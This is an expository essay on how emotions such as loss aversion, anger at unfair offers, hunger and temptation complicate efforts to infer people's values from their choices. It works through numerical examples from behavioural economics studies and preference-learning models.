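*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) reports two studies in which people predicted that a loss in a gambling task would affect them more than an equal gain. When they gambled, losses affected them less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would rationalise a loss and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. On this account, the student refuses because she is wrong about how tails will feel. Charpentier and colleagues found no such asymmetry even in expected feelings, and on their account she refuses because of the weight she gives to the loss.

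### Arousal before the choice

Feelings left over from something else could also affect the student's decision. Asutay and Västfjäll (2022), in *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making*, had 101 people accept or reject 50 gambles each. After every result, participants rated their valence and their arousal, which ran from sleepiness to high activation. The model let these ratings shift λ for the next gamble:

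$$\lambda_t = \lambda + b_V \times \text{valence} + b_A \times \text{arousal}$$

Asutay and Västfjäll found that higher arousal went with greater loss aversion, greater risk aversion and more consistent choices. Valence wasn't reliably associated with any of them, so a program that measured only how pleasant people felt would have missed the connection. The association with arousal remained when they controlled for the result of the previous gamble, but they didn't manipulate arousal or preregister their analysis.

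The effect was also small. A rise of one standard deviation in arousal added between 0.01 and 0.07 to λ. The participants weren't loss averse on average, with a λ between 0.96 and 1.09. Using the middle values of these estimates, the model implies that the average participant would lean towards accepting the student's bet unless arousal rose about three standard deviations above its usual level.

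The link between arousal and consistency could also cause a problem for a learner that gives more weight to consistent choices. It would treat choices made during high arousal as better evidence of what people value, although they may only be better evidence of what people do when aroused.

### If feelings are how people hold values

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a value learner that omits affect misses much of what it is meant to learn. He starts from the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which a situation delivers now, and value, which includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. He proposes that the brain groups situations that have led to reward under common concepts, and that the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept records its value. For example, someone who has been assaulted may feel afraid just thinking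 about walking down the same street. Similarly, a learning program lowers the value of states that lead to a bad one.

Sotala proposes that an AI system map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, then use the map to rank outcomes. He prioritises "liking" something over "wanting" it, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

The student's feelings about the two results of the bet favour accepting it, by 2.79 to 2.14. A program that followed this proposal and inferred her values from those feelings would accept a bet that she refuses, even though it included affect.

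Sotala could reply that feelings depend on context, and that "a bet I might lose" is a concept with its own unpleasant feeling. Charpentier and colleagues asked how results felt, not how it felt to face a bet. But if the program also counts the feeling of facing a bet, it needs a way to tell a value from a fear the student would rather not act on. Sotala concedes that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire not to want a drug.

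### If some feelings are mistakes

Another approach is to count the feelings that an outcome actually causes and leave out passing moods and feelings that people mispredict. If Kermer and colleagues are right, correcting the student's forecast makes the bet more attractive, because she has overestimated the pain of losing in particular.

With Charpentier and colleagues' figures, the same correction makes the bet slightly less attractive. The student's expected feelings of +2.79 and −2.14 become experienced feelings of +2.18 and −1.75. Both shrink, but the feeling about the win shrinks more because £10 is the larger amount. She will now refuse if she gives the loss 1.24 times the weight of the win, rather than 1.30. Correcting people's forecasts therefore doesn't always make them bolder. A program needs data on which forecasts are wrong and by how much, and choices alone don't provide it.

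Removing the influence of arousal would change little, at least if the effect is as small as Asutay and Västfjäll found.

Dread is harder to dismiss as a mistake. Dawson and Johnson point out that someone who accepts a bet has to live with it until the result comes in. They add to a bet's utility the pleasure of looking forward to a win and the dread of a loss, both of which build up over the wait. In a simplified version, where a loss itself matters no more than an equal gain, the student's bet is worth

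$$2 + \alpha T\,(5 - 3\sigma)$$

where *T* is the length of the wait, α is how vividly she imagines the results, and σ is how much stronger dread is than pleasant anticipation. Dawson and Johnson's survey results suggest a σ of about 3. This is a rough figure, because it depends on a very small estimated effect of expecting to be better off. If α is 0.05, as in their worked examples, the bet is worth 2 − 0.2*T*. She should accept it if she will learn the result at once and refuse it if she must wait more than ten periods.

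If a student turns down a favourable bet because she correctly predicts that she would dread the result while waiting for it, her refusal is not an error, since the dread would have been part of what she experienced. A program could test for dread by varying the delay, because a student who simply hated losing money would also refuse a bet that was settled immediately. But someone would first have to think of dread as a possible cause.

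### If one number is not enough

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the utility function itself. They argue that people hold several values with no common scale, so people sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function has to rank the two options or assign them equal utility, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard such functions as approximations at best.

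They propose a three-stage model of decisions, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Charpentier and colleagues' model fits this scheme fairly well, with *F* as an evaluation and the ω weights as the weighing. The scheme also makes sense of the finding that losses get extra weight only when they appear beside wins, because it allows the weighing to depend on context.

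The bet is poor evidence that some values lack a common scale, since both outcomes are sums of money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, and a small bet looks like such a task. Their objection would have more force if the student stood to lose something other than money on tails, such as a friend's trust.

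De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes a complaint that does apply to the bet. A utility function can record how much someone values an outcome, but it doesn't record why. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where *r(o)* is what the outcome is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference that the person believes *o* makes to some further outcome *x<sub>i</sub>*, multiplied by how much that outcome matters.

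Suppose the student needs her £6 for the bus. Losing the money is worth −6 to her. She also believes it would give her a 50 per cent chance of having to walk home, which is worth a further −10. The loss is then worth −6 − 5 = −11, and the bet is worth 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, so she refuses. A program that models only money will fit a λ of 1.83. If she buys a bus pass, the bet becomes worth +2, but the program will still refuse it for her because it has recorded a dislike of losses instead of her need to get home.

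The same formula can handle feelings. Replace the walk with an evening of misery, valued at −10 units, and suppose she thinks losing has a 50 per cent chance of causing it when the true chance is 10 per cent. By her own estimate, the bet is again worth −0.5. With the true chance, the loss is worth −7 and the bet is worth +1.5. A program that had recorded her reason could tell her that her forecast was probably wrong, or correct it for her.

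De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether it should do the latter. He asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health. Evidence could correct the smoker's mistake, but a student who predicts her feelings perfectly and still gives the loss 1.3 times the weight of the win has no false belief to correct. Treating that extra weight as part of her values, or as a bias to remove, requires a normative assumption that can't be inferred from her bets or her ratings.

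## Rejecting an unfair offer: fairness or anger?

A program that infers what someone values may also need to estimate how much she cares about what other people get. Economists often study this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, say £10. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If she accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. When strangers play only once, a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

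Xiao and Houser (2005) report in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* that, in decades of experiments, responders have refused offers of around 20 per cent of the total about half the time, and smaller offers more often. A responder may refuse because she dislikes unequal outcomes or because the offer has made her angry.

### From a refusal to a dislike of inequality

Reward learners can use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed for people who care about equality:

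$$u(x,y) = x - \alpha\,\max(y-x,\,0) - \gamma\,\max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here *x* is the person's own money and *y* is the other player's. Her utility falls by α for each pound the other player has more than she does, and by γ for each pound she has more than the other player. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences*, call α "envy" and γ "guilt". Despite those names, the formula depends only on the two amounts of money and has no term for how the person feels when she chooses.

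Suppose the proposer offers £2 and keeps £8. Accepting leaves the responder £6 behind, so it is worth 2 − 6α to her. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth 0. If she refuses and makes no mistakes, then 2 − 6α is below 0, so α is above 1/3. The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{accept})} = \beta\,(6\alpha - 2)$$

If β is 1 per pound and she refuses such offers 65 per cent of the time, α comes to 0.44.

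A program could then apply this number outside the game. Suppose her employer offers her a £1,000 pay rise as part of a deal that gives an equally paid colleague £4,000. With α at 0.44, the program would value the deal at 1,000 − 0.44 × 3,000 = −320 and turn it down for her. That might be right if she hates being paid less than other people. But if she refused £2 out of anger at a greedy stranger, the program has cost her £1,000 for no good reason.

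### When refusing costs only the responder

The impunity game changes one rule, letting the proposer keep his £8 whatever the responder does. If she refuses, she gives up £2 and falls £8 behind instead of £6. Refusing is worth −8α and accepting is worth 2 − 6α, so accepting is better by 2 + 2α, which is positive for any non-negative α. A deliberate refusal would require α to be below −1, meaning that she enjoys each pound of the proposer's lead more than a pound of her own.

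In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version where the proposer never learned of the refusal. In that version, a responder who refuses doesn't reduce inequality, punish the proposer or tell him anything.

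A learner could still attribute the refusals to random error. If we assume that the unfair offers were all 2 out of 10 and use the middle of each range, 65 and 35 per cent, the Fehr–Schmidt formula reproduces both rates exactly with α at 1 and β at 0.155. But someone with a β that low would also refuse an even split 32 per cent of the time. In Xiao and Houser's experiment, all 59 responders who were offered half or more accepted.

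A better model keeps β at 1 and adds a term, *s*, for what the responder gains by refusing an insulting offer. The log-odds of refusing are then *s* + 6α − 2 in the ultimatum game and *s* − 2α − 2 in the impunity game. Solving the two equations gives α = 0.15 and *s* = £1.69, and the model predicts that fewer than 1 per cent of even splits will be refused. Without *s*, the ultimatum game alone gave an α of 0.44, so on these figures nearly two-thirds of the apparent dislike of inequality reflected the omitted gain from refusing.

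But *s* could stand for either self-respect or anger, as with the bicycle seller. Yamagishi and colleagues interpret the refusals as support for a theory that emotions are commitment devices. On this theory, anger or moral disgust leads people to ignore the immediate consequences of their actions, which preserves their integrity and earns them a reputation for acting consistently. A refusal can therefore leave someone worse off at the time even if a tendency to refuse benefits them over the years.

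### Evidence that anger is not enough

Other experiments have found far fewer refusals in the impunity game. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), each pair of players divided points either equally or 80 to 20. Responders knew which game they were playing but proposers didn't, so unfair offers were about equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game.

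Treating those offers as 2 out of 10, the same calculation gives

| Experiment | Refused, ultimatum game | Refused, impunity game | α | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues (midpoints) | 65% | 35% | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| Buskens and colleagues | 33.3% | 6.5% | 0.25 | −0.17 |

The estimates of α are fairly close, but *s* has almost nothing to explain in the second experiment. A program trained only on that experiment's responders could omit *s* with little harm.

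Buskens and colleagues also found that responders reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, where they refused them less often. Sensors on their faces picked up frowning at some unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict refusal. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes of Fairness-Related Decision Making* reports a similar pattern with divisions of ¥50: people refused unfair offers less often in the impunity game, even though they rated the offers less fair.

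These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that anger simply overrides self-interest. They fit better with the idea that anger is a desire to hurt the proposer, because an angry responder who can't hurt him has no reason to give up her money. The finding about frowning also counts against the first idea, but not decisively, because the anger was mild, with a highest average rating of 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4.

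Buskens and colleagues object that Yamagishi and colleagues used set-ups in which responders might doubt that a real person had made the offer. Their own design has a different weakness as a test of anger, because each responder played 24 rounds of the impunity game and an insulting offer may provoke less anger by the twentieth. The size of *s* is therefore unsettled and may depend on how seriously people take the offer.

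### A message and a ten-minute wait

In the ultimatum game itself, experimenters can change the circumstances of an offer without changing the amounts. Xiao and Houser had 148 pairs of students divide $20. In 86 of the pairs, the responder could send the proposer a written message with her decision. The message cost nothing and couldn't affect the offer, which the proposer had already made.

Among responders offered $4 or less, 12 of 20 refused when they couldn't write a message, compared with 6 of 19 when they could. Fifteen of those 19 wrote messages that independent readers judged to express negative emotion. One responder took the $4 and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" The sample is small, and the reported p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a fall in refusals as evidence. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

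Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, made some responders wait before deciding on an offer. They had 168 students play for €10. All of them filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes, but half the responders did so after deciding and half between seeing the offer and deciding. Among responders offered €1, nobody who decided at once accepted, compared with 66 per cent of those who waited. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 per cent. The questionnaire's content (favourite colours, intelligence-test problems or opinions on social justice) made no detectable difference. Each condition had only 42 responders, and few of them received low offers, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

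The next table converts the refusals of 20 per cent offers into values of α, with β set to 1 for each tenth of the money.

| Experiment | Condition | Refused | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Houser | No message | 7 of 14 | 0.33 |
| Xiao and Houser | Message allowed | 3 of 15 | 0.10 |
| Grimm and Mengel | Immediate decision | 84% | 0.61 |
| Grimm and Mengel | Ten-minute wait | 25% | 0.15 |

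If α measured a fixed dislike of inequality, neither a pen nor a questionnaire should change it.

Waiting doesn't always have this effect. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, ran a large internet experiment with a 24-hour cooling-off period. The delay reduced refusals when people played for tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, but not when they played for cash.

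### The invariance test

These experiments suggest a general way to check an assumed utility. A researcher can take something the utility treats as irrelevant, such as the chance to write a message, change it for a random half of the people, and infer each half's values separately. If the assumed utility is right, the two estimates should differ only by chance. A larger difference means the model has left something out. Parr and colleagues' box worked on the same principle, because the amount in it had no bearing on what an image paid.

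This invariance test doesn't require a model of anger. The assumed utility alone implies that the two estimates will agree, so the tester doesn't need to know how the delay affects a responder. The delay only has to change whatever that utility omits.

A learner can't explain Grimm and Mengel's figures for a typical responder by keeping the utility's α fixed and supposing that waiting changes β, making people more careful or more careless. Changing β moves a person's refusal rate towards 50 per cent or away from it, but never across it, and the observed rate fell from 84 to 25 per cent.

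Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If a responder is just as angry after 24 hours, the two estimates of α will agree even though both are wrong. The cash players in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment may have refused on principle, or they may have become angry again when they returned to the offer.

The test can also give a false positive if the change affects the outcome after all. A message that shames the proposer punishes him without the responder having to give up the offer, so a responder who consistently wanted to punish him might reject the offer when unable to write a message and accept it when able to. Xiao and Houser acknowledge this possibility, and also that writing may make people feel better.

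Two studies offer some evidence on which it is. *Generalized Negative Reciprocity in the Dictator Game* studied a game in which the recipient has no say, and found that writing to the person who had made an unfair offer eased people's negative feelings, with no detectable difference by whether the message was passed on. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, which used a different game, found what its title states. If both results carry over to the ultimatum game, relief isn't enough to stop people refusing, and it matters that the proposer gets the message. A utility that includes what the proposer learns might then pass the test.

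The results of replacing the proposer with a computer are even harder to interpret. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* notes that responders refuse significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. This reveals an omission only if the assumed utility penalizes responders for getting less than a computer. If it penalizes them only for getting less than another person, it already predicts the drop in refusals.

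### Which estimate should a program use?

Suppose a program bargains over £10 for someone like Grimm and Mengel's responders. It will refuse anything below £2.75 if it uses the α of 0.61 estimated from immediate decisions, but accept anything above £1.16 if it uses the α of 0.15 estimated from delayed ones. If the other side offers £2, the program has to choose between the two estimates, and the invariance test shows that they differ but not which one to use.

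Spending ten minutes answering questions about something else gives people time to calm down, but it may also make them stop caring about an insult that they would, on reflection, want to resent. The delayed decision is therefore not necessarily a better guide to their values. Grimm and Mengel ask what the immediate decisions reflect if the delayed ones reveal true preferences, given that nobody was rushing the responders.

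A responder who can send a message may not have to choose between taking the money and objecting. If she refuses £2 because refusing is her only way to object, a program could accept the money for her and send the complaint. The program would need information that she cares about objecting, which the α from the standard game doesn't contain.

### Reputation, self-image and norms

A failed invariance test doesn't show that the missing term is an emotion. A responder might reject an unfair offer because she wants to protect her reputation and suspects that someone will find out about her decision. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* compared public decisions with private ones, where reputation couldn't matter. People rejected unfair offers more often in public but still rejected some in private, so reputation seems to explain some rejections but not all.

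A responder might also refuse because accepting would make her think less of herself. In *I'm Worth More than That*, Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010) found that people with a generally positive disposition refused more unfair offers, and that people prone to negative feelings refused fewer. If people refused because they couldn't control their bad feelings, one would expect the opposite. Dunn and colleagues suggest that cheerful people think they deserve better.

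*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012) offers a related explanation, that people refuse unfair offers so that they aren't put in an inferior position. It also found no correlation between refusing unfair offers and behaving generously or cooperatively in several other games. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that extraordinarily altruistic adults refused no more often than a comparison group. So a program can infer little about how kind someone is from her refusal of £2.

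Norms can change refusals too. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 200 people played the ultimatum game for themselves, then decided for someone else, then played for themselves again. While deciding for the other person, they saw whether that person would have accepted or refused each offer. In one condition, the person wanted to refuse even offers that gave them more than the proposer. Participants in that condition became more likely to refuse such offers for themselves and rated them as less fair.

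A learner that fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula before and after would find that γ had risen, although the participants' circumstances hadn't changed. The participants may have adopted a new value or just copied what seemed to be expected. Zhang and colleagues found that a model in which participants inferred the other person's envy and guilt best described their decisions for that person, so people themselves seem to do something like inverse reinforcement learning with this formula. A later section covers research that inferred fairness preferences from a television game show.

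### Sadness and disappointment as well as anger

Even when a feeling does prompt a refusal, it may not be anger. In *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions*, Heffner and FeldmanHall (2022) had participants report their feelings on a square grid, with pleasantness along one side and arousal along the other, because asking directly how angry they were might have suggested the answer. Participants first marked where 20 emotion words, such as "angry" and "happy", belonged on the grid. Then 715 of them played an ultimatum game and marked how each offer made them feel before accepting or refusing it.

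Heffner and FeldmanHall trained a neural network on the positions of the words to estimate which emotion each mark likely represented. When people rejected an offer, the average probabilities were 13.5 per cent for sadness, 12.8 for disappointment and 12.5 for disgust. Anger came fifth, at 10.3 per cent. Anger ranked first only for the most unfair offer, 5 cents out of a dollar, where it was practically tied with sadness and disgust.

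The ranking is uncertain. The network identified the right word only 36 per cent of the time, although chance would have given 5 per cent. When Heffner and FeldmanHall used each person's placement of the words instead of the group's, disgust came first at 9.4 per cent, and anger, at 8.0, was almost level with disappointment. Some people also placed "angry" in the middle of the arousal scale, which suggests a quiet anger that the network could misclassify.

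A simpler analysis that ignored the words gave firmer evidence. Refusals most often went with very unpleasant feelings and moderate arousal, almost twice as often as with equally unpleasant feelings and high arousal. A learner that detected anger from a racing pulse would therefore miss many of the refusals that came with bad feelings. In Asutay and Västfjäll's gambling experiment, however, arousal but not valence was linked to loss aversion, so a feeling term that works for one kind of choice may fail for another.

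Two measurements of people's feelings may not be enough. Kim, Bong and colleagues (2024), in *Prosocial emotions predict individual differences in economic decision-making during ultimatum game*, also asked 476 people whether their feelings were directed at themselves or at others, and how much control they felt over those feelings. People refused offers more often when they felt less pleased and less in control than they had expected. The shortfall in pleasure predicted refusals better than the shortfall in money did.

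The same feeling term may not suit everyone, either. Kim and colleagues grouped participants by how they responded to 30 offers that ranged from stingy to generous. Only 76 responded mostly according to how fair the offers were. Another 165 accepted 83 per cent of the time, and 130 accepted 18 per cent of the time. Low stakes may partly explain why these two groups were indifferent to the amounts, because each dollar in the game was worth one real cent.

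## Choosing food when hungry or tempted

People who order food in advance have to guess how hungry they will be when it arrives. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, studied these guesses among 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose a free snack to receive in a week. Apples and bananas were the healthy options, and crisps, nuts, Mars bars and Snickers bars were the unhealthy ones. A week later the researchers came back, claimed not to know what people had picked, and let everyone choose again.

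Some employees made their first choice just after lunch, when most would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also scheduled each delivery for one of these two times and told everyone when to expect the snack, which gave four groups of 50.

| When ordering | At delivery | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Took an unhealthy snack at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
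| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The last column follows, give or take a point, from Read and van Leeuwen's figures for people who changed their minds.

People ordered more unhealthy snacks if they expected to be hungry at delivery, which makes sense because sugar and fat relieve hunger quickly. The increase was 30 points if they were full when ordering and 34 if they were hungry. (The paper's text gives 36, but its table implies 34.) Being hungry while ordering also added about 20 points, although that hunger is irrelevant to a snack that arrives a week later.

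When the snacks arrived, every group took more unhealthy ones than it had ordered. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit swapped it for something unhealthy, while 5 of the other 101 swapped to fruit.

### Hunger now and hunger later

Suppose a program uses the Boltzmann rule, with β at 1, to infer how much more these employees value an unhealthy snack than fruit just after lunch. It gets −1.05 from the orders of people who were full, −0.24 from the orders of people who were hungry, and +0.85 from what the first group took at delivery. If utility depended only on the snacks, all three numbers should be the same.

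Adding hunger at delivery to the description of the outcome would fix part of the problem, as adding guilt did for the shopper who returned her change, because chocolate for a hungry person is a different outcome from chocolate for a full one. But hunger at the time of ordering isn't part of any outcome, so by the invariance test its effect on the estimates shows that the model omits something.

Read and van Leeuwen call this an empathy gap, following work by George Loewenstein. People find it hard to imagine what they would want in a different bodily state. After a huge dinner they plan to skip breakfast, and when they shop hungry they buy food they later regret. In the snack study, the gap was about the same size in both directions, and people only partly accounted for their future hunger. Read and van Leeuwen varied hunger by time of day and didn't ask anyone how hungry they were, so late-afternoon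 tiredness may explain some of the effect.

An ordinary record of grocery orders is harder to interpret, because the shopper's guess about her future hunger is also unknown. Suppose she prefers chocolate to an apple for next week by one unit of utility. Chocolate could be worth 3 units more than an apple to her when she is hungry and 1 unit less when she is full, with both states equally likely in her view. It could also be worth 5 units more when she is hungry and still 1 unit less when she is full, if she thinks the chance of being hungry is only a third. Both descriptions give a preference of one unit. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, explains that, in general, ordinary choices can't identify people's beliefs unless the observer assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state. His solution needs further bets on a second event that the person has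 no stake in once she knows the state. Read and van Leeuwen reduced the problem by announcing the time of delivery.

The swaps at delivery can't all come from an empathy gap. People who ordered when full, for a time when they would be full again, could predict their later desires from their current ones. Yet 62 per cent of those who ordered fruit swapped it at delivery. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The smokers know how strong the craving is, but they are willing to demand self-control only from their future selves.

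People can swap a snack they ordered in advance without being weak-willed. For example, a worker might like chocolate one unit more than apples, except on the one day in ten when she has toothache and likes it 20 units less. If she orders before she knows whether she will have toothache, she should choose the apple, because the expected loss from chocolate (0.1 × 20) is greater than the expected gain (0.9 × 1). On the day, she will swap the apple for chocolate nine times out of ten, even though her preferences are consistent. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, study designs of this kind, in which people may learn something between the two choices. They find that, for a common class of preferences, only a narrow pattern of data can rule out a consistent chooser.

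### Modelling the temptation

If programmers think that people give extra weight to immediate pleasures, they can build this into their model of how people plan and infer the temptation and the reward together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this, using the example of a walk past a doughnut shop.

Read and van Leeuwen give a standard formula for this kind of temptation. In its simplest form, it is

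$$U = u_0 + \kappa\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots)$$

where *u*<sub>0</sub> is the pleasure available now, the other terms are later pleasures, and κ is the weight on everything that isn't immediate. A consistent person has a κ of 1. In their example κ is 0.5, a "virtue" gives 25 units in the first period and 200 in the second, and a "vice" gives 100 in each. If both are available now, the vice wins by 150 to 125. If both are a period away, the virtue wins by 112.5 to 100. The person will plan on the virtue and then take the vice.

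This invented example uses the same pleasures divided by 25. A woman leaves home and can turn left to a doughnut shop or right towards a vegetarian café. She turns right, but halfway along the road she reaches a second doughnut shop, goes in and eats a doughnut.

A program considers three descriptions of her. She may be a consistent person who values a doughnut at 9 and a café meal at 8, or a consistent person with those values reversed. Or she may be a tempted café-lover with a κ of 0.5, who gets 1 unit from the café meal at once and 8 later, and 4 units from a doughnut at once and 4 later. At home, the tempted woman prefers the café by 4.5 to 4, and she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. Outside the second shop, the doughnut is worth 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, while the café is still down the road and worth 4.5. With β at 2, the Boltzmann rule gives these probabilities:

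| Description | Turns right | Goes into the second shop | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts, consistent | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Prefers the café, consistent | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Prefers the café, tempted | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

A program with only the two consistent descriptions can't use the walk to choose between them, however often she repeats it, because both give the walk the same low probability. Suppose the program also includes the tempted description, and starts with probabilities of 0.45 for each consistent description and 0.10 for the tempted one. The probability of the tempted description rises to 0.42 after one walk and to 0.83 after a second identical walk. The probability that she values the café more, summed across descriptions, rises from 0.55 to 0.71 and then to 0.92. A navigation app based on this inference might suggest a route without a doughnut shop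 on it.

The inference relies on a lot of prior knowledge. The program needed the right discounting formula, plausible values of κ and β, and the information that doughnuts bring pleasure early and salads bring it late. The inference also depends on the assumption that she knew about the first doughnut shop. If she didn't, turning right isn't evidence that she preferred the café.

Hunger could also explain her walk. Suppose she sets out for a salad, gets hungrier on the way than she expected, and by the second shop would get more out of a doughnut. Eating one would then not be a lapse of self-control, and an app that steered her away from the shop would deprive her of food she had good reason to want. A program could distinguish hunger from temptation by observing her on the same walk after a large lunch, when she should still be tempted but no longer hungry. Read and van Leeuwen's results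 suggest that both affect what people choose. Of the people who had ordered fruit, 82 per cent switched to something unhealthy if they were hungry at delivery, and between 62 and 69 per cent did if they were full.

A single κ also may not fit everybody, or even one person all day. In the snack study, women ordered slightly fewer unhealthy snacks than men but took significantly more at delivery. In the experiment described in the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you’re hungry*, people either fasted for 10 hours or ate within two hours of the test, then chose between some chocolate bars now and more of them later. According to its full title, hunger "impacts decisions for food and non-food items". If hunger changes κ, a learner that fits a fixed κ will attribute some of the change to the food. In *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010), hungry and full people chose between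 pairs of snacks that differed in taste, portion size and delay. A learner could use such data to estimate a separate weight for each feature in each state, provided the state was recorded.

Plans also influence behaviour. Read and van Leeuwen noticed after the fact that people seemed to anchor on what they had ordered. Among those who were hungry at delivery, the group that had ordered more fruit also took slightly more fruit. A model leaves out this influence if it treats the choice at delivery as a new decision, as the model above treats the choice at the door of the doughnut shop.

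Evans himself doubts that the method will work for every bias. In an interview with Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, he gives the example of someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Is this a bias, he asks, "or your value of living for the moment?" Anyone who uses a formula for temptation has already assumed it is a bias, because the formula puts the extra weight on the present in the planner, while someone who believed in living for the moment would put it in the reward.

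### Withholding judgement

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) use a more cautious criterion that doesn't require a model of the mistake. It ranks option A above option B only if the person never chooses B when both are available. If she picks the apple in one state and the chocolate in another, it ranks neither above the other.

Suppose a canteen always stocks apples, crisps and chocolate. On Monday, full after lunch, a worker picks an apple for the next day. On Tuesday, hungry at five o'clock, she takes chocolate. She has not yet chosen crisps, so apples and chocolate both count as better than crisps, and only their order relative to each other is undecided. On Wednesday, full but bored, she takes crisps. She has now chosen each snack when the other two were available, so none counts as better than another.

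A Boltzmann learner would infer from the same three choices that she likes the snacks equally, and might serve her whichever is cheapest. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't justify that inference either. Under their criterion, as long as the canteen stocks the same snacks, further choices can never restore a ranking she has contradicted.

A single slip contradicts a model that assumes a person always picks the better of two snacks. Someone who picks the better one 88 per cent of the time has only an 8 per cent chance of doing so 20 times in a row. In Read and van Leeuwen's study, about 75 of the 200 people switched between fruit and an unhealthy snack, so for over a third of them, two choices did not settle which they preferred.

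The criterion can still exclude options that nobody picks in any state, such as a rotten banana. It also doesn't require the program to decide whether the worker's hungry choices or her full ones reflect her values, which is an advantage if a wrong answer would do serious harm. But it gives little help to a program that has to choose something for her delivery box.

Discarding suspect choices would preserve more comparisons. If the program ignores Tuesday because she was hungry, apples and crisps both rank above chocolate. If it ignores Monday, on the theory that people order fruit to look virtuous, chocolate and crisps both rank above apples. Deciding which day to ignore requires the kind of normative assumption that the criterion was supposed to avoid.

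### Measuring how long people take

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses a different kind of evidence to interpret inconsistent choices. It starts from the problem illustrated by the worker with occasional toothache, who picks chocolate nine times out of ten. The apple is better for her on average, because chocolate is so much worse on the bad days. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that random variation is symmetric, so that the option chosen more often is also better on average. Without some assumption about the shape of the variation, we can infer nothing about average utility from choice frequencies.

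Response times can replace that assumption because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. The worker takes the apple at once when she has a toothache, but hesitates on other days, when chocolate is only slightly better.

Let *p* be the share of choices that go to option *x*, and let *F<sub>x</sub>*(*t*) be the fraction of those choices that the person makes within *t* seconds. *F<sub>y</sub>*(*t*) is the same for option *y*. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that *x* has at least as high an average utility as *y* if

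$$p\,F_x(t) \;\ge\; (1-p)\,F_y(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

This means that, for every time limit, the person must have chosen *x* within the limit at least as often as *y*. Suppose someone chooses between chocolate and an apple 100 times and picks chocolate 60 times. She made 20 of the chocolate choices and 10 of the apple choices within one second each, and 45 and 25 within two seconds. Chocolate passes at both limits. If she had made 25 of the apple choices within one second, chocolate would fail at that limit.

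To see why the condition works, let *D* be the utility of *x* minus the utility of *y* on a given occasion. It varies from one occasion to the next, and its average is

$$\text{average of } D = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D > v) - P(D < -v)\big]\,dv$$

If bigger differences always produce faster choices, the choices of *x* within *t* seconds are exactly those where *D* is above some amount *v*, and the choices of *y* within *t* seconds are those where *D* is below −*v*. The condition therefore means that the expression in square brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative. The observer doesn't need to know how many seconds go with a given difference in utility, but the number must be the same for both options.

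The test doesn't give the wrong answer for the worker with toothache, but it doesn't identify the right one either. Apples are ahead at short time limits and chocolate is ahead by the end, so neither passes.

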